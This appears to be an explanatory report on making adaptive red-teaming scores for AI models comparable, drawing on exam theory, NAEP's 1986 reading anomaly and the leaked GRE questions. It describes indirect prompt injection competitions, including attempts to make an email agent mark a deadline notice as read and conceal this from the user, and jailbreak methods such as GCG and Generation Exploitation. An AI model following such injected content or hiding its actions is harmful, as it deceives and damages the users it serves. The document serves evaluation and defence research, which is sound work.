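# Making adaptive adversarial evaluations of AI models comparable across models and over time

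## What an adaptive attack score measures

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI model misbehave, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a weapon or to forward a user's private files to a stranger. Companies, government institutes and academic groups run such tests before and after a model's release, and usually call them red teaming. The results used to be mainly qualitative lists of weaknesses, but they are increasingly reported as a number, which readers then compare across models. If one model scores 5% and another 20%, the first can be called safer only if both faced equally severe tests. The tests are generally not equally severe when the attacker adapts each attempt to how the model has just responded.

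### The parts of an evaluation

The *target* is the AI model, or the deployed system built around it, that is under attack. The *attacker* is the person, program or other AI model that produces the attempts. Each attempt serves a *goal*, one harmful request or action that the attacker wants the target to carry out, and a *judge* (a person, a model or a fixed rule) decides whether the attempt succeeded. The attacker works within a *budget* of attempts, hours, money or computation. A larger budget can raise the success rate considerably. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried attacks on five tasks 25 times each instead of once.

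Gray Swan, a company that organises public attacks on AI models, ran a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The models were acting as agents, using tools such as email or a code editor. Attackers could write into one piece of outside material that the agent would read, a method called indirect prompt injection. In one scenario, they tried to make an email assistant mark a notice of a critical deadline as read. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and an AI model then scored whether the agent's reply hid this from the user.

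The *attack success rate* is the share of goals that the judge counts as reached, under a stated budget and a stated rule for counting. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name misleadingly suggests a share of attacks. Some evaluators do count attacks. Gray Swan, for example, divides successes by attempts in its published rates. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, had a rate of 0.5% by attempts but 35% by goals (13 of 37 scenarios). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, had a rate of 8.5% by attempts and 100% by goals.

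Chouldechova and colleagues also borrow from statistics the distinction between an estimate, here the reported rate, and an *estimand*, the quantity the evaluator wants to know. An adaptive attack score has two plausible estimands. One is how often this attacker, with this budget, would succeed against this target. The other is the target's *resistance*, its underlying tendency to withstand attacks regardless of the attacker. People who call one model safer than another usually mean something like resistance, which nobody can observe directly.

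### Static and adaptive attacks

The simplest evaluation sends every target the same list of prompts and counts the failures. These prompts are *static attacks* because the evaluator fixes them in advance. An *adaptive attack* depends on what has happened so far. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker observes the defence, and describes an adaptive attacker as one who revises the attack after seeing the outcome of each attempt.

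*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system, built at Microsoft Research, that revises its tests in response to the target's answers. An attacking model writes a test, the target answers, a judging model scores the answer, and the system uses the recorded scores to guide the next round. Early rounds cover 12 kinds of risk. After that, the system mostly chooses which risk to test by random draw. For each risk, it draws a number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, where *f* is the number of failures in *n* tests, and it tests the risk with the highest number. The numbers tend to be higher when failures have been common and vary more when tests have been few. Two targets that fail in different places therefore get different tests from the same system, even with the same starting material.

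Evaluators want attackers like this because defences that hold against fixed attacks often fail against tailored ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

How much an attacker adapts also depends on what it may carry over from one target to the next. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker refines its attempts separately for each defence and starts afresh on every web page. In another of the paper's settings, it reuses pages refined against a different agent, without querying the new target. Those attempts are adaptive against the old agent but static against the new one, so calling an attack "adaptive" does little to show how hard it tested a given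 target.

### Resistance and difficulty

Exam theory offers a way to separate the target from the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats each attack as an exam question, or *item*, which the target answers correctly by resisting. The probability that it does so is

P(resist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the target's resistance and *b* is the *difficulty* of the attack, meaning how hard it is to withstand, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the target resists half the time. The parameter *a* is how sharply the item separates targets. A target one unit above the attack's difficulty resists 62% of the time with *a* = 0.5, 73% with *a* = 1 and 88% with *a* = 2. The formula uses *θ* and *b* only through their difference, so adding ten to every resistance and every difficulty would change no prediction. The zero of the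 scale is therefore arbitrary, and a value of *θ* can be interpreted only after it has been tied to known attacks or known models.

Now take two models, one with *θ* = 1 and one with *θ* = 0, and set *a* = 1 throughout.

| Difficulty of the attacks | Model with *θ* = 0 resists | Model with *θ* = 1 resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% |

In any row, the more resistant model scores better. But suppose the attacker probes each model for its limit and then keeps attacking at that difficulty. It settles on attacks of difficulty 1 against the model with *θ* = 1 and difficulty 0 against the model with *θ* = 0. Both models then resist half the time, so their scores don't show that one is a full unit more resistant than the other.

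If *p* is the share of attacks resisted, the formula can be rearranged as *θ* = *b* + (1/*a*) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At *p* = ½ the logarithm is zero, so *θ* equals *b*. Any difference in resistance then appears in the difficulty of the attacks, not in the score.

Adaptive exams for people behave similarly. Hirose (2025), in *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade*, notes that matching questions to ability pushes the share of right answers toward one half, though it was 35% in a university mathematics system that gave only five or seven questions per test. Examiners estimate the difficulty of each question beforehand, so they can report ability instead of the raw score. According to *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010), Lord observed in 1952 that the raw score depends on the test taken but ability does not. A newly invented attack has no prior difficulty estimate.

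The tie arises only if the attacker's effort depends on the target. An attacker that only wants to win has no reason to stop at the target's limit. If it had attacks of difficulty 1, it would use them on the weaker model too, succeed 73% of the time, and so reveal the gap. In practice, effort can depend on the target for several reasons. The AIMS Lab chapter recommends choosing the attack whose difficulty is closest to the target's estimated resistance, because that attack yields the most information. An attacker that starts with mild attacks and escalates only after a refusal also roughly matches its attacks to the target, though not on purpose. Attack difficulty can also rise with resistance over time, if attackers improve about as fast as models do.

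Using the strongest attacks creates a different problem, shown in the bottom row of the table. Against attacks of difficulty 4, the two models fail 98% and 95% of the time, which is too close for a modest sample to tell them apart. Many of the results that Nasr and colleagues report are similarly close to 100%. Rates this high were ideal for their aim of showing that the defences could be broken, but they are almost useless for ranking defences.

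The Gray Swan competition provides some evidence that real attacks differ in difficulty in the way the formula assumes. Afterwards, the organisers took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them on all the others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. This is roughly what a single scale predicts, since attacks that break a resistant model should mostly work on less resistant ones, while weak attacks should fail on more resistant ones. However, participants could copy what had worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may inflate the transfer rates. Zhang and colleagues also found that the order of their seven targets changed between plain conversation and tool use, so *θ* is better read as resistance within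 some domain of attack than as a fixed property of the whole model.

### Three comparisons

People use attack scores to compare two models tested by the same attacker, two versions of a model tested on different dates, and results from different studies. Each comparison supports a different kind of decision, and the equal-scores problem arises in each in a different way.

A company or public body choosing which of two models to deploy needs to test both against the same attacker. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents comparative tests as a guide for that choice. Keeping the attacker constant removes a large source of variation. Zhang and colleagues tested a single target, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven models as attacker and judge, 49 runs in all. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%, counting false claims and needless refusals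 as well as harmful answers. On a fixed list of prompts, the same target failed between 0% and 5.5% of the time, depending on the judge. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation across the 49 runs, and the choice of judge for 5.6%.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the same target failed 9.7% of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 attacked and 77% of the time when GPT-5.5 did. If *a* = 1 in the response model, the judge is accurate, and all attempts within a run are equally hard, GPT-5.5's attacks were about 3.4 units more difficult. That is more than three times the gap between the two models in the worked example.

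Using the same attacker on every model does not guarantee the same attempts. The Gray Swan replay did hold the attempts constant, by testing every model on the same pool of old attacks. Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, failing 2.5% of the time, but the order of the weakest models changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest by a wide margin in the live competition, failed 45% of the time in the replay, while Qwen3 VL 235B failed 53% of the time. The two measures therefore rank Gemini and Qwen in opposite orders, and neither ranking is clearly better, since the pool consisted largely of attacks that had worked on the less robust models.

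A developer that has retrained a model or added a safeguard wants to know whether the change helped and whether the new version is fit for release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for a full assessment of the most serious risks before a model goes on the market. Companies may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A company that reuses an old attack result for a new version is assuming that both versions would score similarly.

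In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the upgraded version of October 2024 was significantly more robust than its predecessor against existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded against the upgrade 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for the upgrade, using separate tasks to build and measure them. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. On the same assumptions as before, that is a rise in difficulty of about 3.5 units. Comparing the 81% with the older version's score on existing attacks could suggest that the upgrade had weakened the model, even though the upgrade was more robust when both versions faced the same attacks. To find out which version better withstands tailored attacks, evaluators would need to put equal effort into tailoring attacks to the older one.

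Repeated competitions raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the Gray Swan competition in late 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection, which produced the report, is an AI developer whose model is entered in a related contest. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. This keeps the test current, but it also means that a lower attack success rate in August than in April could come from more robust models, harder scenarios or different participants.

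Researchers compare scores from different studies when they claim that a new defence beats an old one, and engineers do the same when they choose a defence from the literature. But the studies may differ in attacker, goals, judge, budget and counting rule all at once. The problem can arise even within a single paper. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmarks its designers had used, and they warn that the results are not necessarily comparable across defences.

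Regulation can depend on the same kind of comparison. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) exempts a company from publishing a summary of its risk report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the Code also drops the requirement for independent outside testing if a model is already proven comparably safe. The Code lets a company judge similarity from any public or private information available to it. If the evidence on the reference model comes from another organisation's tests, the exemption depends on comparing studies whose attackers may have differed in skill, time and access.

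## How adaptive exams for people keep scores comparable

For decades, exam boards have compared the scores of people who answered different questions. Adaptive testing places people on a single scale when their questions came from one bank, and *equating* does the same for people who took different tests, often years apart. Both techniques require examiners to know how hard the questions are. In two well-documented cases in the United States, examiners' estimates of difficulty turned out to be wrong or were at risk of becoming wrong.

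### A computerised adaptive test, step by step

In a computerised adaptive test, software picks each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Before the exam opens, in a step called *calibration*, the examiners have many people answer the questions in the bank and use the results to estimate each question's difficulty *b* and sharpness *a*. They use the response model already given for attacks, with a candidate's ability in place of a target's resistance. After calibration, they treat *a* and *b* as known.

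The exam software starts with a provisional estimate of the candidate's ability, often the average for past candidates, and picks a question suited to that estimate. After each answer, it revises the estimate and picks the next question. It stops when the estimate is precise enough or the candidate has reached the maximum number of questions.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1980 for a particular way of picking, as Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, recount. The software should choose the question with the most *Fisher information* about the candidate's ability *θ*:

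I(*θ*) = *a*²P(1 − P)

Here P is the probability that a candidate of ability *θ* answers correctly. Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down the candidate's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions the candidate has answered. For a given *a*, a question gives the most information at P = ½, where its difficulty equals the candidate's ability, and little when the candidate is almost certain to get it right.

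The table follows one candidate through four questions, all with *a* = 1.

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | none yet |
| 2 | 1 | wrong | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | right | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.2 | wrong | 0.68 |

One right answer does not give a usable estimate, because it fits an ability of 10 even better than an ability of 1. Chang and Ying's procedure therefore moves to harder questions until the candidate gets one wrong. After that, the software can look for the ability that makes the recorded answers most probable. When *a* = 1 throughout, this is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. After two questions the condition is

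1/(1 + exp(−*θ*)) + 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − 1))) = 1

and the solution is *θ* = 0.5. At that ability, a question of difficulty 0.5 carries 0.25 units of information, one of difficulty 1 carries 0.235 and one of difficulty 2 only 0.149. The software picks the first. The candidate gets it right, the estimate rises to 1.22, and the nearest available question has difficulty 1.2.

A second candidate gets the opening question wrong, then a question of difficulty −1 right, one of −0.5 wrong and one of −1.2 right. These results mirror the first candidate's, so the estimated ability is −0.68. Both candidates answered two of four questions correctly, yet their estimated abilities are 1.36 apart. Their raw scores are equal for the reason already given for attacks, but the difference in ability can be recovered because the difficulty of each question is known.

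But four questions are far too few to rely on. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.03, so a gap of 1.36 could easily be due to chance. Chang and Ying prove that, when *a* = 1 and questions of every difficulty are available, the estimate converges on the true ability and its standard error approaches 2/√*n* after *n* questions. That is 0.4 after 25 questions and 0.2 after 100. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 questions. If every question had *a* = 2, each could provide four times as much information, and 12 would be enough. If the bank lacks questions at some difficulties, the estimate still converges, but more slowly.

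Sharper questions give more information than blunter ones only when their difficulty is close to the candidate's ability. If the two are two units apart, a question with *a* = 2 carries 0.07 units of information and one with *a* = 1 carries 0.10. Chang and Ying therefore favour blunter questions early on, while the estimate is still poor, and sharper ones later. They also construct an extreme case in which the sharpness grows with the cube of the question number. An unlucky run of wrong answers at the start can then keep the estimate more than one unit below the true ability, even if the candidate answers every later question correctly. No real bank contains such questions, but the example shows that an adaptive exam is guaranteed to give a sound estimate only if its rule for picking questions meets certain conditions.

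### Why the choice of questions does not bias the score

An adaptive exam gives stronger candidates harder questions, so the choice of questions is related to ability. Statisticians treat the questions a candidate never saw as missing data. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) examines, for several exam formats, when the reason for the missing answers is *ignorable*, meaning that an examiner can estimate ability from only the answers the candidate gave.

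In an adaptive test it is ignorable, and the argument is short. Write *q* for a question and *y* for an answer. The probability of the whole record, for a candidate of ability *θ*, is

P(*q*₁) × P(*y*₁ | *q*₁, *θ*) × P(*q*₂ | *q*₁, *y*₁) × P(*y*₂ | *q*₂, *θ*) × …

The terms for the answers contain *θ*, but the terms for the choice of question do not, because the software chooses each question using only the questions and answers already in the record. When the examiner compares how well abilities of 1 and 0 fit the record, the choice terms are the same for both and cancel. The examiner can therefore use the same formula as if the questions had been fixed from the start.

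van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*, give the formal version of Mislevy and Wu's result: the unseen answers are missing at random, but not missing completely at random. The first phrase means that the gaps depend only on what is in the record. The second would mean that they depend on no answers at all, as when software draws questions by lot.

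The distinction matters when an analyst does more than compare how well different abilities fit the record. In the simplest of van Rijn and colleagues' examples, everyone starts with question A, then goes on to B if they get it wrong or C if they get it right. Everyone who answers B has therefore got A wrong. A standard check for unexplained links between the answers to two questions can wrongly flag this as a flaw in the response model, so the researchers had to adjust the check for the routing. The raw share of right answers is also misleading, because it reflects the routing as well as the test-taker's ability.

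The argument fails if the choice of question depends on answers that nobody recorded. Mislevy and Wu also consider exams that let candidates choose their own questions. Suppose a candidate of ability 0 reads two questions of difficulty 0 and, if they can answer either, attempts one they can answer. They have a 50% chance of being able to answer each, so they will get the attempted question right 75% of the time. An examiner who ignored the choice would estimate their ability at ln 3, or about 1.1. Similarly, an attacker who tries many attacks in private and logs only the promising ones makes the target model look weaker than it is. The exam method therefore requires a complete log of attempts.

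The other condition is that the difficulties are known. Mislevy and Wu's proof assumes this, as van Rijn and colleagues point out. Examiners can't judge difficulty by the share of correct answers in an adaptive exam, because a hard question that only strong candidates saw and an easy one that only weak candidates saw may both have been answered correctly half the time. They can estimate difficulties and abilities together, but only if the analysis includes all the answers used to choose the questions, along with anything outside the exam that influenced the choice. For example, a school might give easier booklets to pupils it already believes to be weaker. Human attackers often know a model's reputation before they start, so anyone who estimates the difficulty of attacks from their results faces the same complication.

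Han and Guo warn in *Impact of Violation of the Missing-at-Random Assumption* that data from adaptive exams measuring several abilities at once may not meet the missing-at-random condition, although data from adaptive tests of a single ability do. This can happen, for example, when answers about one ability influence which questions are asked about another, and the analyst then looks only at the answers about the second ability.

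Examiners can also test the theory by comparing adaptive scores with scores from fixed tests. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) did this when it introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance exam for graduate school. Durso, Golub-Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The Introduction and Comparability of the Computer Adaptive GRE General Test*, found that the verbal and quantitative parts gave scores comparable to those from a fixed test on computer.

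### Putting two tests on one scale

Adaptive testing keeps scores comparable when all the questions come from one calibrated bank. If next year's exam uses a new bank, the examiners have to link the two exams. *Linking* means putting scores from different tests on one scale. *Equating* is the strict form of linking, which makes the scores interchangeable.

The simplest design uses a single group of people who take both tests. Any difference in their average scores then comes from the tests, apart from the effects of practice and fatigue, which examiners can balance by having half the group take the tests in reverse order. In the random-groups design, each person takes only one test. Examiners randomly split the candidates in half, give each half a different test and assume that the halves are equally able. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the halves' average abilities will typically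 differ by chance by about 0.04 with 1,000 people in each half, and by about 0.45 with ten.

Evaluators of AI models rarely have hundreds of different models to divide into random groups. But they can give the same model both tests without practice or fatigue affecting the results, as long as each test starts with a fresh copy that has no memory of the other test.

Neither design works when last year's candidates are no longer available. Examiners then use *anchor items*, which are questions that appear unchanged in both tests. Suppose three anchors had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first round, and a new calibration in the second round puts them at −1.4, −0.4 and 0.6. The zero of each scale is arbitrary, and here the analysts set it at the average ability of that round's candidates. The anchors look easier by 0.4 because the second group was stronger by 0.4. The analysts correct for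 this by adding 0.4 to every difficulty and score on the second scale, so a candidate who scored 0.5 in the second round gets 0.9 on the first-round scale.

Now suppose the third anchor has leaked. Many second-round candidates already know the answer, so the calibration puts its difficulty at −0.6 instead of 0.6.

| Anchor | First round | Second round | Second round, third anchor leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
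| 1 | −1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Shift to add | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The analysts now add 0.8 instead of 0.4, so every score comes out 0.4 too high, even for people who never saw the leaked question. The candidate with 0.5, for example, gets 1.3 instead of 0.9. The examiners would also report that the second group was 0.8 better than the first, twice the true improvement.

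In this example, the analysts could catch the error by comparing the anchors. The first two give a shift of 0.4 and the third gives 1.6, so the third is suspect. With 20 anchors instead of three, the same leak would move the average by only 0.06. But if all the anchors had become easier by the same amount, they would all give the same wrong shift. Comparing them would not reveal the error, because it shows only whether some anchors have changed more than others. When the anchors are attacks, this error would probably arise because developers train newer models to resist well-known attacks. The old attacks then become easier to withstand even if the models are no better at withstanding new ones.

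A correct shift alone does not make scores interchangeable. Neil Dorans and Paul Holland listed five conditions for this in 2000. The tests must measure the same thing and be equally reliable. The conversion must be symmetrical, so that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original. The conversion must also be the same whichever group of people analysts use to calculate it. Candidates should have no reason to prefer one test to the other.

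The last condition can fail even when two tests are correctly linked, if one is more precise than the other. Suppose a candidate of ability 0 needs a score of 0.5 to pass, and errors are normally distributed. This candidate passes about 31% of the time on a short test with a standard error of 1, but only about 5% of the time on a longer test with a standard error of 0.3. A weak candidate therefore has a better chance on the short test, even if their average score is the same on both. Adaptive exams can avoid this by stopping at a fixed standard error instead of a fixed number of questions. Two attack evaluations of very different sizes have the same problem, even on a shared scale.

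### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969 to find out how achievement changes over time. In its 1986 reading test, 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to read much worse than in 1984. For the 17-year-olds, the fall equalled about two years of normal progress. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director did not believe the result because 13-year-olds showed no such fall, and neither did the tests of other publishers and of the states.

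ETS, which ran the assessment for the government, looked for a mistake. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out that changes to the assessment, alone or in combination, were responsible, and they could not estimate the effect from the existing data. The test and the pupils had both changed between 1984 and 1986, so the scores alone could not show which had caused the fall.

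The Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the majority blamed the test's design and administration. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their background, which may have hurt weaker readers most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. But one member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and that a move away from phonics in the early grades might explain part of it. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast.

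An experiment in 1988 did more to settle the matter than the experts' argument. NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to pupils in the same year. If comparable groups of pupils score differently on the two versions, the versions must be responsible, because any changes in schooling and curriculum since 1986 apply equally to both groups. Testers call this a *bridge study*.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). They concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). Most of the large apparent fall probably arose because the 1986 test put questions from 1984 in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes the fall partly to changes in the order and context of the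 questions. The explanation was incomplete, and NAEP still declined to publish the 1986 figures as part of the trend. Testers still quote the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which comes from the 1990 analysis.

The repeated questions were meant to serve as anchors, but their difficulty changed between the two years even though their wording stayed the same. NCES, the federal statistics office responsible for NAEP, calls this a context effect, meaning that the answer to a question depends on where the question appears in the booklet. The response model assumes there is no such effect. An evaluator takes the same risk when replaying an old attack inside a new agent system with different tools or instructions.

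NAEP responded by splitting into two assessments. As Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, a paper for the US National Research Council, the "main" assessment could now follow changes in teaching, while a separate long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures from one round to the next. Keeping the content fixed protected the trend, but it also preserved ideas from the mid-1980s about what pupils should learn. The two assessments also sometimes gave different results. In science in 1996, the gap between boys' and girls' scores was larger on the trend assessment, possibly because it used more multiple-choice questions.

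A test can change in difficulty even if its questions stay the same. Kolen gives an example from Zwick, a science question about acid rain that NAEP used in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. It became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. Testers call this gradual change *drift*. Drift can also make questions harder as they become dated.

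One of the two designs that Kolen considers most promising would let a test change, as long as the old and new versions overlap each time. NAEP did something similar in 2004, when it modernised its trend assessment and, among other changes, began providing accommodations for pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, a chapter of the official report, compares the results of the old and new versions. Running both versions is more expensive than replacing the test outright, but it lets testers measure the effect of a change instead of guessing at it.

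### The memorised questions of the GRE

The adaptive GRE ran into trouble because its questions did not stay secret. In 1994, about 420,000 students were due to take the exam, a quarter of them on computer. The paper version was given four times a year with new questions each time, but the computer version was available almost every day, and ETS could not replace its questions daily. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," its president, Nancy Cole, told the Los Angeles Times (1994).

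Kaplan, an exam-preparation company, set out to show that this was a weakness. It sent 22 people to take the exam in nine cities and memorise what they could, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*. Kaplan said that questions were repeated often enough for them to reconstruct much of the test. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reported that ETS temporarily suspended the computer version when Kaplan showed it the results in December 1994, though ETS had no evidence that any student had cheated in this way. ETS also sued. Viadero (1998) reports that Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

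How much an ordinary candidate could have gained is less clear. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) quotes a claim that someone who took the exam twice in six months would know half the questions. It also quotes ETS, which denied this and said the question pools were too large for memorising to work. Later evidence favours Kaplan. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of ETS, cites sworn testimony in which Cole accepted that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. Cole was also concerned by how much the tests that Kaplan's people took had overlapped.

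Picking the most informative question naturally produces this kind of overlap. If every candidate starts from the same estimate, and nothing else limits the choice, every candidate gets the same first question. Candidates of similar ability then keep getting the same later questions, while much of the bank goes unused. The size of the bank is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a cheat would need to learn. Holding back the most discriminating questions until late in the exam, as Chang and Ying suggest, also helps spread use more evenly. ETS promised more pools and hundreds of additional questions.

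The response model gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that the first candidate in the worked example had known the answer to the fourth question in advance. The estimate would have been 1.83 instead of 0.68. A longer exam dilutes a single leak, but it offers no protection if a steady share of the questions has leaked. Let that share be *f*, at every level of difficulty, and let *a* = 1. The software keeps raising the difficulty until the candidate gets half the questions right, which happens when

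*f* + (1 − *f*)P = ½

where P is the candidate's chance on a question that has not leaked. If a fifth of the questions have leaked, P is 0.375 at that point, and the estimate settles about 0.5 above the true ability. More questions do not correct this. They only shrink the standard error around the wrong value. If half the questions have leaked, the equation has no solution for any real ability, and the estimate climbs until the bank runs out of harder questions.

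## Two published jailbreak scores that could not be compared

Published attack scores are often based on different definitions of a successful attack and different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such differences made it impossible to compare two published scores for *jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse.

### One response against 392

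In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their method, Generation Exploitation, needs only control over how random the model's answers are. The other, GCG, needs the model's internal weights, which it uses to revise the prompt over 500 steps. Huang's team reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

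The two scores followed different counting rules. For GCG, the team generated one response per goal, using the final version of the prompt. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge evaluated only that one. So Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is roughly the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG's 0.31 is the share for which its one response succeeded.

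If each response succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this comes to 98%. If all goals were equally easy, a method that worked on 0.56% of tries would score 0.89.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran Generation Exploitation on 100 harmful requests, with 49 responses per request at every setting, to measure how often a single response succeeds. The single-response rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, which is below GCG's 0.31, although the two figures come from separate experiments. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Most of the method's apparent strength therefore came from the number of tries. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries,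 taken from the 500 versions of the prompt it produces as it runs.

Giving attacks the same limit on responses can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal for two other attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one that uses a fixed template. The rewriting attack scored 32 percentage points higher when it could draw up to 25 responses and the template drew one. When each could draw at most five, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

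Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others less than 60%. The comparison is rough because Chu's team used a different judge, but it suggests that anyone who reports a new jailbreak's success over many tries should first show that it beats repeating the unmodified request.

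Many of the 160 requests are harmless, so the 83% is not the share of dangerous requests that the model will answer. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The result may also depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to the same model 100 times each, at a common default setting. A rule that looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while an AI judge counted half. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

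### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to write down a *threat model* with three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful, and the judge approximates it in practice. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the tested goals are meant to represent. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what it may do and what resources it may use. Together with the counting rule, these three parts define the estimand.

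Two scores are comparable if comparing their estimands would answer the question at hand (*conceptual coherence*) and each score accurately estimates its estimand (*measurement validity*). The Generation Exploitation and GCG scores do not meet the first requirement. Comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one in a drug trial, and a larger sample would not fix the problem.

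Success rates with the same name may not be comparable, because they may follow different counting rules. Researchers have used "Top-1" for both the share of goals reached by at least one prompt template and the share reached by the best single template. If an attacker has two templates, and each works on a different half of the goals, the first rate is 100% and the second is 50%.

The goal distribution makes comparisons between kinds of harm hard to interpret. A model that fails more often on hate speech than on crime may have faced hate speech attacks that were harder to resist. If the list of goals for each kind of harm is a fair sample of what users ask, the comparison shows which failure is more common in use.

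As the leaked exam questions showed, giving everyone the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison, and it is not always necessary. For example, a fair test for toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French. Similarly, an adaptive attacker can send different attempts to different targets, and the scores can still estimate the same quantity, such as the share of goals that this attacker reaches within 100 attempts.

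### Why an average cannot be converted

Putting the single-try score into the formula for *k* tries corrects a mismatch only if every goal is equally easy. Each row of this table has the same average score on a single try.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every goal | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20% on half the goals, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
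| 100% on a tenth of the goals, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For a given average, the *k*-attempt rate is highest when all goals are equally easy, and lowest when attempts at each goal either always or never succeed. A single-try score of 10% is therefore compatible with any ten-try score from 10% to 65%.

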